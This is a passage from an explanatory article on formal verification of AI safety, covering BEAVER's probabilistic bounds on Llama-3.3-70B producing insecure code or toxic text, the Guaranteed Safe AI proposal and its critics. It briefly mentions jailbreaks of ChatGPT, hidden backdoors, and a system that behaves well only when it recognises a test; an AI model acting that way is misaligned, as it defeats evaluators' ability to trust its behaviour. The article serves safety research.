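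BEAVER works on a large model because it uses only the model's probabilities, without analysing its weights, so a larger model makes each step slower but does not loosen the limits. The main difficulty is long responses, because the tree grows very quickly with length. Wadhwa and colleagues capped responses at 16 or 32 tokens, and a typical prompt took about two minutes.

They called a prompt safe if at least 90% of the response probability passed the check, and risky if less than 90% did. For Llama-3.3-70B they tested 300 prompts for each task, most of them designed to provoke bad behaviour:

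| Check | Risky | Safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insecure code | 155 | 25 | 120 |
| No toxic text | 279 | 1 | 20 |

Most of these results prove that the model misbehaves. On the toxicity task, repeated sampling with the same budget proved only 34 prompts risky, because each sample checks only one response and duplicate responses add no information. A prompt can count as "safe" even if up to one response in ten fails, and the toxicity check is itself a neural network that can be wrong.

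A proof about one prompt does not apply to others. Because Wadhwa and colleagues drew their prompts at random from a larger set of adversarial ones, they could conclude with 95% confidence that at least 46% of the prompts in the insecure-code set are risky for Llama-3.3-70B. They also examined models that write out their reasoning before answering. In two such models, the draft code in the reasoning often passed the check, but the final answer was provably risky for 22% and 49% of the drafts that passed.

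*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly aims to prove bounds on the probability of rare harmful outputs. Earlier methods only estimated this probability, with no guarantee of accuracy.

### The proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that the most capable AI systems need far stronger evidence than tests of this kind provide. Dalrymple worked at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which launched Safeguarded AI, a research programme based on similar ideas. The co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Clark Barrett, who co-created Reluplex.

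They give several reasons why testing is not enough. Users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. A developer can hide a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect. An advanced system might recognise a test and behave well only during it. They use bridges as a model for a better approach. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4%.

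A guaranteed safe system, in their definition, has three components:

- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings
- a **safety specification**, which states which effects are acceptable
- a **verifier**, which produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model

The proof about the car in a crosswind already has this form. Its world model is the rules of motion, its specification is that the car stays near the centre line, and its verifier combines Marabou with a theorem prover. Dalrymple and colleagues want the same for systems that act in the wider world. In their proposal, the world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, erring on the side of caution where possible. They also propose that society should ideally choose the acceptable level of risk collectively.

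The guarantee can be a proof, a correct upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches such a limit as the computation continues. A program can check a proof certificate, but experts would have to audit the world model and the specification, as they do for aircraft.

### Can anyone specify harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a system that must never take an action likely to cause harm to a person. They concede that neither "harm" nor "cause" is easy to define formally, though they cite theoretical proposals for both. They also suggest defining the terms for particular settings, or combining several specifications to rely less on any one of them.

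Critics doubt that the proposal will work for the most serious risks, such as misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone posts it with a false caption, so a specification that covers only the photograph cannot classify it. A specification that includes the audience would need a model of what those people already believe. The developers of BEAVER met the same problem on a small scale. They found no complete formal specification of harmfulness, so they used checks that a program can run, and the value of their proofs depends on how well those checks capture harmfulness.

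The reply is stronger in narrow settings. A limit on a drug's concentration is a workable definition of one kind of harm, and pharmacologists can examine it, but it doesn't cover the other ways a treatment can hurt a patient.

### Can a world model be accurate enough?

Some supporters hope for machines that provably cannot synthesise dangerous DNA. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does. Among the most detailed simulations is one from 2022, which covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A model would also need measurements to start from, and a 2024 map of one cubic millimetre of human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

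This objection is strongest against a guarantee that relies on predicting what a new virus would do. A cautious world model can avoid that prediction by treating every sequence as dangerous unless biologists have approved it. The theorem would then be that the machine makes only sequences on the approved list. This is a claim about software and may well be provable. However, the machine would reject many harmless sequences, and the biologists who write the list could still make mistakes.

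A correct safety proof applies to a real machine only if the machine's circuits and software match the ones it describes, and an inspector would need to confirm that they do. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot check which model is answering.

### Are the networks too large?

The results on transformers support the critics here. The bounds for a 33-million-parameter model are vacuous, and the proofs about Llama-3.3-70B each cover one prompt and a short response. Nothing suggests that a verifier could soon show that a frontier model is harmless on every prompt.

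Supporters reply that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, so nobody has to verify an arbitrary network. One such design uses a small, verified component to check the outputs of a large, unverified model before they take effect. For example, a language model could recommend doses of vancomycin, and a short program could block any dose that would take the predicted concentration above the safe limit. The proof would involve the program and the model of the patient, but not the language model's weights. Kaulen and colleagues similarly describe using safeNLP's classifiers to filter what reaches a larger system.

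A gatekeeper helps only if every action that matters passes through it and if blocking an action is safe. Withholding a dose can harm a patient, and an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. With text, the gatekeeper itself has to recognise harm, which brings back the problems of specification and embeddings. Wadhwa and colleagues also point out that an attacker can remove the gatekeeper once a model's weights are public, so it gives no protection in that case.

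Engineers can also verify the ordinary software around a model, such as the code that isolates it from the internet or controls what it may access. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly supports using AI to build verified software but denies that this work can replace work on AI safety. The speaker also thinks that replacing general AI with verified tools would be uncompetitive.

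### What AI-written proofs have changed

In 2024 some supporters expected AI systems to prove theorems as well as a person with a doctorate by 2026. They were right, and in autumn 2026 Metz reported in *The New York Times* that several companies were building AI systems to verify software in Lean. Barrett co-founded one of them, &Truth. Verifying an application by hand takes years, and these companies hope to do it in hours or days. The proof about Signal's encryption code took four weeks, which suggests that their goal is realistic for at least some important programs.

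This strengthens the case for verified gatekeepers and for verifying the software around a model, because cost, once a good reason to dismiss both, is now a much weaker one.

AI's help with proving does less to answer the other objections. Critics already expected this help in 2024. They argued that the harder work comes earlier, in writing the specification and modeling the world, and that an AI able to do this work might itself be dangerous. Metz notes that even for ordinary software, someone must first specify how the program should behave, and designers cannot foresee everything that will happen in use.

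Better provers have not yet made it practical to verify large networks. An AI system might find a proof for a particular transformer, or explain more of its weights than human researchers have. But bounding attention is NP-hard whichever prover is used, and a proof still has to account for the errors that no explanation covers.
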